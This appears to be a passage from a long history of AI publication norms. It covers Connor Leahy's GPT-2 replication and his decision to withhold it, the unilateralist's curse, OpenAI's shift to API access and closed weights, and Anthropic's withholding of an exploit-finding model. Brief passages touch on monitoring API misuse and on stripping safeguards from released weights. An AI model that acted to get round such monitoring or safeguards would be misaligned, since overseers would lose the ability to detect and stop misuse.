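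The messages that OpenAI staff exchanged before the announcement would be stronger evidence than anyone's memory of them. If staff had dismissed the danger in private while describing it to journalists, the critics would be right. If OpenAI had withheld a model it could have sold, without telling the press, that would be good evidence against the charge. The GPT-2 decision could not provide such evidence, because OpenAI was not selling the model and had told the press before anyone else.

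## The student who was persuaded not to release his copy of GPT-2

In June 2019, Buck Shlegeris of MIRI discussed GPT-2 with Connor Leahy, a computer science undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich. Leahy believed he had copied the full GPT-2, which OpenAI was still withholding, and had announced that he would release his copy on 1 July unless someone changed his mind. Six days later, he wrote that someone had changed his mind.

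### How Leahy built his copy

Leahy had taught himself machine learning in his spare time. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, his technical account of the project, he estimated that he had spent about 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and €600 to €800 of his own money on it. He had never before worked with a transformer, the type of model that GPT-2 is, or with TPUs, the specialised chips he used to train his copy. He told Shevlane that most people who had studied AI as undergraduates could have done the same if they had the computing power.

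He got the computing power from Google, which had given him free use of some TPUs through a programme for researchers and start-ups. These TPUs had too little memory for a model as large as GPT-2, and he had more or less given up when Google's staff emailed to ask how he was finding the hardware. He sent detailed comments and mentioned that he had been trying to build GPT-2 but needed a much bigger cluster. He was in a lecture when he read their email offering him one, and he was astonished.

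Leahy valued the computing at about $43,000. Willison (2026) quotes a calculation that OpenAI's own training run would have cost about the same at 2019 prices. According to the passage he quotes, a program called nanochat can now take about three hours and $73 to train a model that scores higher than GPT-2 on a set of 22 tests.

Leahy tried to copy GPT-2 partly because he distrusted authority and assumed that OpenAI, which he had once admired, was hoarding the model out of corporate greed. He also told Shevlane that OpenAI had turned the model into a myth, and that "it was much cooler to do something scary". OpenAI had hoped that withholding GPT-2 would limit how many people copied it at first, but the mystique gave Leahy a reason to try.

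He made a more public-spirited case in an essay of about 11,000 words. He thought releasing the model might help people learn to cope with misinformation online, much as Zhang had argued in The Gradient. He also objected to relying on software to recognise fake text, because people would then only be trusting a machine's judgement instead of their own.

CSET later described Leahy's plan as "deliberate defiance" of OpenAI's strategy, which is only partly right. He had already released a model slightly larger than the biggest one OpenAI had published by then, so he wasn't deferring to its schedule. But he opened his essay by asking readers for arguments that might convince him he was wrong, and he gave them about three weeks to respond.

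### What changed his mind

The essay reached readers well outside machine learning. Leahy heard from cryptocurrency enthusiasts and a Spanish website about pregnancy. He thought most of those who replied wanted him to release the model. Rowan Zellers, who had led the work on Grover, shared the post and argued that if even an undergraduate could rebuild GPT-2, that reflected badly on staged release.

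Leahy had emailed OpenAI when he published the essay. By the next day he was on a video call of about an hour with Jack Clark, the head of its policy team, and Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, two of GPT-2's creators. Clark explained the possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had in its announcement, citing Russian disinformation on social media during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy learned that OpenAI had discussed the decision internally far more than he had thought, and he stopped thinking of the company as a behemoth. He took the dangers of releasing GPT-2 more seriously after the call, but he still meant to release his copy.

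OpenAI could evidently give a fuller account of the risks than the general list the EFF had complained about, but even that account did not persuade a friendly listener who had asked to be persuaded.

Leahy then spoke to Shlegeris, whose employer he greatly admired. Shlegeris conceded at the start that releasing GPT-2 would do little direct harm, which was what Leahy and OpenAI had been arguing about. Shlegeris cared more about whether laboratories would take their time over later, more powerful systems, which they are more likely to do if other researchers accept delay as normal. He saw the staged release of GPT-2 as an early step towards that norm, and Leahy was about to undermine it.

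On this view, whether OpenAI was right about GPT-2 hardly matters. If a laboratory delays a release, other researchers ridicule it, and a student publishes the same thing a few months later, the laboratory has lost some of its reputation and achieved very little. The next laboratory with doubts will remember this, and its system may really be dangerous. If researchers respect a delay that turns out to be unnecessary, they lose only a few months' use of one model.

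Leahy agreed at once. He told Shevlane that the field's existing rule was "publish everything or we will make fun of you", and that he had been part of the problem. He thought there was a small chance that GPT-2 would become a textbook case, and he did not want to be famous as the first to break the new norm. In the essay announcing his decision, he wrote that researchers should not penalise one another for safety concerns "even if they ultimately turn out to be wrong", because penalties would lead to a race to the bottom.

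OpenAI had justified withholding GPT-2 by citing the danger of misuse. Shlegeris defended the decision with an argument about race dynamics that OpenAI had not used in its announcement. An OpenAI employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron gave a similar reason in private, saying that the field needed practice at withholding things while the stakes were low.

Leahy did not dwell on the limits of his argument. A norm that protects every laboratory claiming to be cautious also protects one whose real motive is commercial, an abuse that Brundage and colleagues had warned about in the Malicious Use report. The norm also covers only the release of finished models, so a laboratory could hold back each model for a year, as the norm allows, while training its successor as fast as possible. Bostrom and Hoffman had worried more about that competition to build AI than about what happened to each model afterwards.

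### The unilateralist's curse

Ben Pace, a member of the team that runs LessWrong, was delighted by the episode. In a post there, he praised Leahy for explaining himself at length and listening to the replies when he could have overruled OpenAI by uploading the model. Pace thought this was how to avoid the "unilateralist's curse", an idea from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016).

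The unilateralist's curse arises when several people could each take an action that affects everyone, and any one of them can do it alone. Even if all of them want what is best for everyone, the decision falls to whoever is most optimistic about the result. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia, but it was Thomas Austin, a landowner, who imported a dozen or two in 1859, thinking a few would do little harm. Their descendants became the country's most hated pest.

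In the mathematical version, an action has a true value *V*, which is negative if the action does more harm than good. Nobody knows *V*. Each person estimates it with a normally distributed error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and acts if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the action is releasing a model and *V* is −1. One person will wrongly release it only if their error is greater than 1, and the probability of that is about 16 per cent. The probability that four people all hold back is 0.84 to the fourth power, or about 0.5, so the chance that at least one of them releases the model is also about 50 per cent.

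| People able to release the model | Chance of release if *V* = −1 | Chance of release if *V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 90% |

If a hundred people are each able to release a model, one of them probably will, even if almost all of them consider it harmful. Leahy's remark that most people with undergraduate training in AI could have copied GPT-2 is therefore worrying, although few of them had $43,000 worth of free computing.

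Bostrom and colleagues suggested several remedies. One is for people to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, although they may still disagree, and sharing the information is sometimes the danger. Another is for each person to require a higher estimate of an action's value before taking it. If such actions are worth zero on average, and their values vary as much as people's errors in estimating them, four people should each act only when their estimate is above 1. In the example, this reduces the chance of a harmful release from 50 to 9 per cent. When release would be beneficial, with a *V* of +1, the chance that somebody acts falls only from nearly 100 to 94 per cent.

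People can also defer to the group without changing their own opinion, which Bostrom and colleagues summarised as "comply in action, defy in thought". Leahy more or less did this, holding the model back although he wrote that he still stood by most of his first essay.

Part of the model fits Leahy's situation well. Anyone who puts a language model's weights online makes them available to everybody, and people who chose to withhold similar models cannot undo this. In OpenAI's report, Solaiman and colleagues wrote that the effect of one publication decision often depends on other people's decisions, and that OpenAI had mostly been unable to find out how far attempts to copy GPT-2 had got. People who do not know of one another cannot compare their reasons before they act, but Leahy made that comparison possible by announcing his plan.

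But the curse does damage only if the action is harmful, and it is doubtful that releasing GPT-2 was harmful. Shlegeris expected little direct harm, and by November OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. If *V* was close to zero or positive, leaving the decision to the most optimistic person would not have mattered much.

The idea can also be applied to the norm that Shlegeris thought Leahy would damage, but it fits less well, because a single defector only weakens a norm, whereas a single upload makes the weights public for good. For instance, the Brown University students released a working copy in August, yet Microsoft still withheld the weights of a much larger language model the following year.

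It is also unclear whom Leahy should have deferred to. Bostrom and colleagues suggested a majority vote, real or imagined, among those able to take the action, but noted arguments for a wider or narrower electorate. Most of those who had built a model of this size by June 2019, such as Zellers's group, were keeping the largest version off the internet, so a vote among them might well have gone against release. However, most of the people who wrote to Leahy favoured release.

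A principle of going along with the group would also have stopped some admirable people. Bostrom and colleagues gave the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American history of the Vietnam War, though most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have disapproved. Leahy had first seen himself similarly, as a hacker freeing information that a powerful organisation was hiding. But Bostrom and colleagues suggested that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong. They also suggested that scientists today are less afraid to defy authority than scientists once were, and so need more protection from the curse.

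An AI-risk critic could apply the same reasoning to OpenAI. It decided alone to publish the GPT-2 paper, which showed every other laboratory how well a larger model worked. If anyone else had made the same discovery and kept quiet, OpenAI made the decision for them because it was more optimistic about publishing.

### Whether the decision was only a gesture

Leahy's copy turned out to be poor. He tested it properly with OpenAI's help and published the results in an *Addendum*. His copy scored a perplexity of 109 on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, which was worse than the record of 99 that GPT-2 had cut to 8.6. Leahy doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which was already public.

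Leahy admitted several beginner's mistakes, including letting his test text mix with his training text and relying on measurements without understanding the mathematics behind them. He said he had got "cold feet" once he realised what he might have, and had announced it without checking. Zellers told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right but had used too little data and probably the wrong settings, and could have done much better with another month and more money.

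A commenter under Pace's post argued that withholding such a model was purely symbolic, because releasing it would have made no difference. The commenter suspected that Leahy changed his mind because important people had treated him with respect. Had he received the same argument with an insult on an anonymous forum, the commenter thought, he would probably have released the model out of spite. The commenter also thought that the copy's failure must have been embarrassing, and that an essay about responsible restraint was the most flattering way out. The commenter added that the model might have been useful to hobbyists without a large company behind them, and asked whether it was good for only well-funded organisations to have the best models.

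Pace said he had formed most of his views on the case before he learned, while writing the post, that the copy was not as good as GPT-2. He thanked the commenter for pointing out how weak it was and edited the post to say so. He agreed that courtesy and status had probably played some part, but thought they explained little. Leahy had still intended to release the model after an hour with friendly people from a famous company, which would be surprising if he only wanted their approval. Leahy had also promised to read every reply, including those from strangers, and Pace found his reasons sensible both before and after Leahy changed his mind. Pace compared the commenter's concession that the arguments "probably" still had to be made to saying that a software company runs on status and incentives, though somebody probably has to write the code.

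The call with OpenAI is weaker evidence than Pace supposed. Leahy had come to distrust OpenAI but admired MIRI, so Shlegeris's approval may have meant more to him. But Shlegeris also had a different argument, which Leahy could accept without admitting he had been wrong about GPT-2. Nobody can separate these influences in a single case.

In a comment that Pace found, Leahy wrote that learning of his failure had at first made him more inclined to release the model, since most of the safety concerns had disappeared. He decided to withhold it anyway, as a mostly symbolic gesture of cooperation, because he thought someone would eventually succeed and researchers should be in the habit of cooperating by then. A small practical reason was that someone else could start from his model and need much less computing to make a good copy.

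If Shlegeris was right that the point was to set a precedent, it is no objection that the decision was symbolic. But the copy's weakness makes the case a poor test of the norm. Leahy gave up some attention and the pleasure of finishing the project, much less than a company would lose by withholding a model it could sell. Not everyone who heard of the episode saw a precedent in it, either. Michaël Trazzi later talked to an OpenAI employee who had met Leahy at the time and mostly remembered that Leahy had not tested his model carefully.

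Another reader of Pace's post thought that Leahy should have written to OpenAI privately and waited a week before announcing anything. Pace replied that the private conversation with OpenAI had not been enough and that Shlegeris had confirmed he would never have talked to Leahy without the public announcement. The reader answered that Leahy could not have known this in advance and could still have gone public after the week.

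Shlegeris's part matters more than Leahy's for understanding how AI-risk critics saw OpenAI's conduct. He worked for MIRI, which had said in 2017 that no AGI project met its standards, and he used his time to help OpenAI's policy succeed. MIRI's *July 2019 Newsletter* (2019) reported, without criticising OpenAI, that staff of OpenAI and MIRI had helped to talk Leahy out of the release. This is good evidence that at least one person at MIRI thought the withholding of GPT-2 was worth defending. It does not show that he or MIRI thought OpenAI had answered the older objections, since he praised a habit of caution but, in Shevlane's account, said nothing about whether OpenAI should be building such systems.

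### Leahy's later views on release

Leahy did not consistently oppose publishing models afterwards. In 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a group of mostly volunteer researchers. In an episode of The Jim Rutt Show podcast (*Transcript of Currents 033*), he discussed the group's aim of building and openly releasing a model the size of GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor. In 2022 EleutherAI published the weights of GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters. *Publication decisions for large language models*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes that model as part of a push for openness in reaction to the secrecy of OpenAI and DeepMind.

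Leahy said that the group had considered each release carefully and had never had a policy of publishing everything. He thought the main danger came from the knowledge that large language models were possible and improved predictably with size, and that knowledge was already public. Releasing the weights would therefore add little danger and would let safety researchers examine how such models work.

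This argument is reasonable, but it fits poorly with the one he had accepted in 2019, when Shlegeris persuaded him to respect another laboratory's caution even where he thought it mistaken. EleutherAI set out to release the kind of model that OpenAI was withholding, relying on its own judgement that this was safe.

Leahy moved back towards secrecy at Conjecture, an AI safety company he co-founded in 2022. By default, Conjecture would not publish its models, a rule close to the one MIRI had adopted for its research in 2018. Leahy explained that non-disclosure by default made the company think about the long-term effects of each result while it could still keep the result private.

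## Closed models after GPT-2: safety or commercial secrecy

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019 and did not release the weights of another language model until 2025. It withheld the weights of GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 in 2023, citing both commercial and safety reasons each time. People who had urged OpenAI to share less got part of what they wanted, but the company was also selling access to the models it withheld.

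### Selling access to GPT-3

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3, a much larger successor to GPT-2, through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sends text to OpenAI's computers and receives GPT-3's continuation, but never the model's weights. The Malicious Use report had described such an arrangement in 2018 as "central access".

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 instead of publishing the model. The revenue would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. GPT-3 was so expensive to run that few small companies could have used the weights. OpenAI could also respond to misuse by restricting or ending a customer's access, which would be impossible once people had downloaded the model.

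The point about expense helps OpenAI less than it seems to. If only large organisations could run GPT-3, most spammers could not have, so publishing the weights would have been less dangerous as well as less useful.

OpenAI first offered GPT-3 to a limited group of customers and reviewed each of their products before launch. It asked how risky the product was, who would use it and how freely they could generate text. It was most wary of programs that could produce large amounts of text from any prompt, and it promised to cut off customers who used GPT-3 for harassment, spam, radicalisation or fake grassroots campaigns.

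The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) opened by noting that OpenAI now wanted to sell what it had once withheld for fear of misuse. OpenAI answered that misuse is hard to prevent once a model is public, which had been its worry about GPT-2, and that an API avoids this problem.

### How one system serves both motives

An API lets OpenAI both monitor its customers and charge them, because each request goes from a customer's account to OpenAI's computers. OpenAI can count the words to calculate the bill, check them for signs of abuse, and close the accounts of customers who break the rules or stop paying. If it had published the weights, it would have lost the ability to monitor users and much of the income. A laboratory might therefore choose an API purely for safety or purely for money.

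Decisions in which the two motives conflict are more informative. Reviewing products and rejecting some reduces sales, so the rules for GPT-3 are some evidence that OpenAI took misuse seriously, though any company with a reputation to protect has reason to avoid spammers. OpenAI (2020) announced in September that it would license GPT-3 to Microsoft, its largest investor, for Microsoft's own products. The licence made commercial sense but did not obviously make misuse easier to detect.

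OpenAI's *Language model safety and misuse*, a review of the API's first two years, reports that misuse often differed from what the company had feared most. OpenAI also found that basic safety research made its models more valuable commercially. A company is likely to do safety work that pays for itself, but customers have little reason to pay for the precautions Bostrom had in mind, which make an AI slower or delay its completion.

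The best later example of successful monitoring comes from OpenAI's (2024) comment to a United States government agency, which described how OpenAI and Microsoft found hackers working for foreign states who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and disrupted their operations. If OpenAI had published the weights, the hackers could have run the models on their own computers without its knowledge. This was an improvement on 2019, when OpenAI admitted that it could hardly observe what governments did with GPT-2, although monitoring does not stop a government from using another developer's model.

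### GPT-4 and the return to open weights

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not disclose the model's size, training data, hardware or training method, citing both competition and safety.

OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights but published a paper with enough detail for others to copy many of its settings. With GPT-4, it also kept the method from its rivals. This was much closer to what Alexander had asked for in 2015.

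In the Charter, OpenAI had said it would publish less because of "safety and security concerns" and did not give competition as a reason. The Malicious Use report had warned against passing off commercial secrecy as caution, but OpenAI did at least later admit to the commercial motive. Secrecy can also serve both purposes, since a leading lab that keeps its methods secret may have more time for safety work, though this helps only if it spends the time on safety.

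OpenAI's 2024 comment weakens the safety case for keeping GPT-4's weights secret. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that anyone with a model's weights can often remove its safeguards, but said this had "limited consequences" for the time being because even its most capable models were "not rated as especially risky". OpenAI had tested whether GPT-4 could help someone create a biological threat and found no significant added risk. By its own assessment, then, fear of catastrophe was not yet a strong reason for secrecy. The remaining reasons were business and the risk of more ordinary misuse, like that by the hackers.

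In April 2025, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, announced that the company would release its first open language model since GPT-2 (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said that start-ups and developers wanted models they could adapt to specialised tasks, run on their own machines and use without sending their data elsewhere. OpenAI released the models that August as gpt-oss. Between GPT-2 and gpt-oss, it had published weights for other kinds of AI, including Whisper, which transcribes speech.

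Lightcap's reason for opening a model was therefore commercial, as was one of OpenAI's reasons for closing GPT-3, so a company's choice to release or withhold a model does not prove that it is being generous or cautious. OpenAI had itself observed in 2024 that companies publish weights to build their brand, recruit staff and attract developers.

The gpt-oss models were also far more capable than GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI had refused to release five years earlier. The change could be consistent with a concern for safety, because other companies had published strong models by 2025 and one more would add less danger. That was part of OpenAI's reasoning when it released the full GPT-2. Still, commercial advantage explains OpenAI's decisions from GPT-3 to gpt-oss more easily than a growing fear of what the models could do.

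### What AI-risk critics made of it in 2020 and 2021

In February 2020, four months before the API's release, Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review published the first prominent account of OpenAI's growing secrecy. She had spent three days at its office and conducted nearly three dozen interviews. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020), Hao found a "misalignment" between what OpenAI professed and how it behaved in private. She described OpenAI as "obsessed with maintaining secrecy, protecting its image", and keeping its employees loyal. She also reported that employees' pay depended partly on how well they followed the Charter.

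Musk reacted by calling for more transparency and for regulation. Inverse's *OpenAI’s idealism was no match for capitalism* also reports him saying that his confidence in Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, "for safety is not high". Musk feared advanced AI as much as most AI-risk critics did, yet he wanted OpenAI to be more open. In 2016, however, he had answered "Yup" to Sutskever's plan to make it less open. These positions are compatible if he was asking for openness about OpenAI's conduct, since a laboratory can keep a dangerous method secret and still let outsiders see how it makes decisions. Bostrom had favoured openness about an organisation's goals and governance for similar reasons.

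Participants on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about catastrophic risks write, mostly discussed whether Hao had been fair. One agreed with the computer scientist Rao Kambhampati, a past critic of OpenAI, that the article had the tone of a hit piece "but without an actual hit". Another advised people not to trust Hao in future.

A third participant objected that effective altruists should take outside criticism more seriously, and found two of Hao's points reasonable. The first was that a company called OpenAI should expect people to demand openness, whatever it had written in its Charter. The second was that OpenAI exaggerated in its announcements. The participant agreed with the decision to withhold GPT-2 but thought OpenAI had presented it with an air of "it's too dangerous and powerful to release", and so had lost the trust of the researchers it wanted to influence.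 The participant also cited OpenAI's statement that it and Microsoft would build a computing platform "which will scale to AGI", which OpenAI had not qualified with "we hope". Someone replied that people made the same complaint about DeepMind, IBM and AI in general.

Few AI-risk critics treated secrecy as the main problem. If they worried about a race, OpenAI's boast about AGI should have troubled them more than the withheld GPT-2 weights, because OpenAI was telling competitors and investors that AGI was within reach.

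In August 2020, someone asked on LessWrong whether OpenAI's work might unintentionally increase the risk of human extinction. One respondent praised OpenAI more clearly than the critics had in anything they wrote about the Charter. The respondent was "quite impressed" by OpenAI's release practices and its decision to cap investors' profits, and thought that in both cases it had acted against its short-term interest for the good of humanity. Both had substantially changed the respondent's opinion of the company.

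The same author still suspected that OpenAI did more harm than good. It seemed to be trying to reach AGI as fast as possible by a different route from DeepMind's, which might bring AGI sooner. The author also expected to disagree with OpenAI's leaders about how hard AI is to control, and thought that alone was reason enough for pessimism. But the author did not hold these views firmly, and said that knowing how the field would have developed without OpenAI, for example, might change them. Another user asked more specifically whether anyone else would have shown as soon that models keep improving as they get larger.

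This answer credits OpenAI with giving something up, which comes close to calling its release practices a concession. That description fits the withholding of GPT-2, which OpenAI was not selling, better than it fits GPT-3. The answer also does not address Hoffman's objection to OpenAI's existence.

In a 2021 Effective Altruism Forum thread, "Why aren't you freaking out about OpenAI?", one participant described how their view of OpenAI had changed. Its launch in 2015 had alarmed them. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant looked like an April Fools' joke until they considered what a board seat might achieve. They were then reassured when Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, joined OpenAI. When OpenAI declined to publish some of its models, they took this as a sign that it was "backing away from their dangerous openness focus". Their worry returned when Christiano left.

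Closing the models answered an objection for this critic, but their confidence in OpenAI depended at least as much on who worked there. Amodei and Clark had also left by then, and another participant noticed that Karnofsky was no longer listed as a director. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, had joined the board.

If Yudkowsky was right, OpenAI could not make amends through its release policy. As one participant in the thread summarised his objection, OpenAI had done its damage in 2015 by splitting the community of people working on AI safety. This participant was not sure Yudkowsky was right and lacked the details to judge. Another participant, who had left OpenAI for DeepMind in 2019, wrote that people with inside experience of OpenAI and a bad impression of it felt constrained from speaking publicly and had conflicts of interest.

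The participant who had been alarmed in 2015 recalled that Yudkowsky had apparently asked the writer of an open letter against OpenAI not to circulate it. The participant concluded that people were trying to improve matters behind the scenes. If these recollections are accurate, AI-risk critics were less content with OpenAI than the public record suggests.

### Whether closed weights slowed the race

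For someone worried about a race, keeping the weights secret would matter most if rivals needed them. In 2022 the researcher Ben Cottier studied nine language models similar to GPT-3 and estimated how much difference various kinds of secrecy had made. Two of the models were GPT-NeoX-20B, from Leahy's mostly volunteer group EleutherAI, and OPT-175B, from Meta. Cottier was 90 per cent confident in each of the ranges in the table.

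| Decision | Cottier's best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A developer publishes all the training settings of a model like GPT-3 | Saves a copier 8% of the computing cost, or $440,000 for GPT-3 | 1–20%, or $68,000–$1.6 million |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-3's training code | Delays EleutherAI by two months | One to six months |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-3's training code | Delays Meta by two weeks | One to six weeks |
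| Developers withhold large datasets and the code for preparing them | Delays EleutherAI by four weeks | One to ten weeks |

Based on these figures, the computing for a copy of GPT-3 cost about $5.5 million. Secrecy about code delayed EleutherAI, a group of volunteers, by months, but it delayed Meta, one of the world's largest companies, by only weeks. The laboratories closest to AGI are more like Meta than like EleutherAI, so the delay was shortest for the kind of laboratory to which Bostrom's argument about a close race most applies.

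Cottier also found that comparable models with public weights did not appear until more than two years after GPT-3. Shevlane estimated the equivalent delay for GPT-2 at four to seven months, so OpenAI's second attempt to limit public access lasted much longer. The cost of training probably explains more of this than secrecy does, since Cottier thought the missing code had caused little delay. Meanwhile, Google and DeepMind had built better models than GPT-3 without having its weights. Cottier was 90 per cent confident that publishing the code for an older model would speed up the leading developers' next releases by no more than a month.

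The rivals needed evidence that a very large model was worth building, and OpenAI supplied it by publishing results and selling the product. Leahy made a similar argument for releasing EleutherAI's models. OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-3 closed also prompted some of the copying. Meta and BigScience, the international research project that built the BLOOM model, both justified their releases by complaining that a few companies controlled access to such systems.

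ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot launched in November 2022, spread the idea much further. OpenAI did not publish its weights either. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter and fears that AI could cause human extinction, calls the launch "a starting gun" for a huge increase in the use of language models and in spending on them. The launch also brought OpenAI money and attention, and helped turn it into a product company. If he is right, someone worried about a race had more to fear from OpenAI selling GPT-3 and its successors than from it publishing the weights of an old model.

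Google, by comparison, for some time neither published nor sold several of its best language models. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that ethical concerns were the most important reason, and that Turc's managers were "genuinely worried" about such models falling into the wrong hands. Google even hesitated to use them in its own products. A company that gives up products offers better evidence of caution than one that sells access. Such caution becomes harder to sustain when a competitor launches a successful product.

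Cottier thought that developers who wanted to slow the spread of AI should worry less about old weights and more about the technical details in their papers. OpenAI withheld those details for GPT-4 the following year. Cottier had estimated a 70 per cent chance that the three leading developers would become more secretive on average each year. The reasons he listed were staying ahead, protecting valuable methods, avoiding regulators' attention, and reducing harm from misuse and the bad publicity it brings. Outsiders cannot tell from the secrecy alone which of these reasons mattered most.

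### Later verdicts on GPT-2

Jack Clark admitted in 2024 that he had misjudged the timing of the danger. He also drew political lessons from GPT-2, and the LessWrong post *GPT2 five years on* reproduces them at length. He had come to prefer a few policies that would be useful in any future to ambitious ones designed for a particular disaster. This put him increasingly at odds with people who wanted to require licences for developing AI, make it harder to release large open models, or halt development worldwide. He argued that governments seldom give back power once they have it, and that drastic proposals create opponents as well as allies. His employer, Anthropic, had an interest in what rules governments made, but he had also spent years dealing with the reaction to a warning that looked premature.

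OpenAI gave a different account in March 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company said it had once believed that AGI would arrive in one sudden leap. On that view, the only way to prepare is to treat present systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which is how OpenAI said it had treated GPT-2. It now expected gradual progress and had adopted "iterative deployment", releasing each system, learning from how people use it, and improving the next one.

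Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, quotes him calling the release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had published larger versions in stages and shared what it learned. Brundage said none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden leap. He feared OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which it would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

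The record from 2019 mostly supports Brundage. Every danger listed in the announcement was a form of misuse that could happen whether or not AI progressed smoothly, and the staged release was plainly an attempt to learn from use. But the employee whom Shevlane calls Cameron said the field needed to practise while the stakes were low, which resembles the rehearsal OpenAI described in 2025. Practice also makes sense if progress is gradual, because publication norms take years to change.

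Mowshowitz thought the concerns looked silly only in hindsight. In 2019 many researchers wanted OpenAI to publish the weights at once, before anybody knew what people would do with them. He argued that iterative deployment should test whether a model is harmless while its developer can still turn it off, which is possible with an API but not once the weights are published. He supported iterative deployment only if developers used it "in part to figure out when to stop". That would answer Brundage's complaint, but it would require OpenAI to treat some results as a reason not to release the next model.

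Nolan also interviewed Robert Trager, an AI governance expert at Oxford, who said that iterative deployment works best when each release differs only slightly from the one before. OpenAI's next system might differ a lot, in which case experience with its predecessor would be a poor guide.

In *Our principles*, published on 26 April, Altman (2026) recalled that OpenAI had been nervous about releasing GPT-2's weights because it was unsure of the effects on society. He called this "a misplaced worry", but said it had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, which he described as one of the most important things it had worked out. This account is closer to Brundage's than to OpenAI's post of the previous year, which presented GPT-2 as an example of the approach that iterative deployment replaced.

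Altman was right about the outcome, since OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse in 2019. That does not show the worry was unreasonable. OpenAI said at the time that it was unsure of its decision, and it learned that GPT-2 was fairly harmless partly by releasing it slowly.

### The comparison with Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, three weeks before Altman wrote this, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from general release because it was dangerous. The model could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software, so Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, to let them repair their systems first. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* pointed out that Clark ran OpenAI's policy team in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic.

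The old suspicion also returned in *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI that described Anthropic's announcement as coming "right out of OpenAI's early playbook". The commentator behind The Algorithmic Bridge (2026) was inclined to believe that OpenAI had been sincere in 2019, but thought it had been cautious because it didn't know what GPT-2 could do.

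Anthropic had much better evidence. Its model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks, whereas Anthropic's previous best model had produced two in several hundred attempts. Willison, quoted in The Decoder, said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create excitement, but he expected the caution was justified this time.

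The delay also had a clearer purpose, because it gave programmers time to repair the flaws that Mythos found. The EFF's objection to withholding GPT-2, that there was nothing to fix, therefore did not apply.

Mowshowitz discussed the comparison at the greatest length. In *Claude Mythos #2* he called GPT-2 completely harmless in retrospect but defended the decision to withhold it. He argued that OpenAI had the first model of its kind, did not know what people could do with it, and had no urgent commercial reason to release it. He rejected the idea that people should collectively get only one chance to warn of danger. In his view, people should judge an alarm by what was known at the time, and an alarm can be "wise but incorrect".

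Shlegeris had persuaded Leahy with a similar argument in 2019. The argument needs some limit, or a company could keep raising false alarms for publicity. Mowshowitz's limit was to judge each alarm by the evidence available at the time. By that test, Anthropic's alarm was much better supported than OpenAI's.

Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, wanted Anthropic to release Mythos publicly in a version that refused requests related to hacking, even if it refused too many. He thought that developers learn more about a model by releasing it, and that keeping models for internal use only is risky. Mowshowitz answered that people defending against hacking needed a head start.

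Anthropic made a model of the same class, Fable 5, generally available on 9 June, about two months after the announcement. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the company restricted Mythos 5 to approved partners. Forecasters on a prediction market that Mowshowitz consulted in April had expected public access around September.

Commercial motives remained. Mowshowitz quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who expected laboratories to keep their best models private more often, not only for safety but also because of limited computing power, economics and competitive advantage. Mowshowitz agreed this was likely, and worried that the public would know less about the most advanced systems while the greatest dangers came from their use inside the companies that built them.

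## What became of the promise to assist a rival, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI had promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first, and to start assisting it. This required no sacrifice from the company while no rival was close. By 2026 Anthropic and Google were among its strongest competitors, and Altman expected OpenAI to have AGI by the end of the year. The promise was still on OpenAI's website, but the company seldom mentioned it, and two state governments had done more than OpenAI to preserve it.

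### Altman's restatement in 2023

In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman's essay on how the company would approach AGI. He named three arrangements that he said gave OpenAI good incentives. The Charter had a clause about "assisting other organizations to advance safety instead of racing with them". OpenAI had capped its investors' returns so that it would not be tempted to deploy something catastrophic for unlimited profit. A non-profit governed the company and could override its commercial interests, even by cancelling what the company owed shareholders.

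Altman's version of the pledge is weaker than the original. The Charter commits OpenAI to assist the rival project, which could include helping it build AGI. Under Altman's wording, OpenAI would assist a rival "to advance safety" and might only share its safety research. Altman kept the idea of not racing but did not repeat the commitment to stop competing.

The words "to advance safety" were not in the draft that Altman sent to Nate Soares of MIRI, who later published his comments on it. The draft also included a statement about the clause that Altman cut from the final essay. Soares left that statement out of his post too, because Altman had asked him not to publish some of the draft, so outsiders cannot tell whether Altman promised more in the draft than in the essay.

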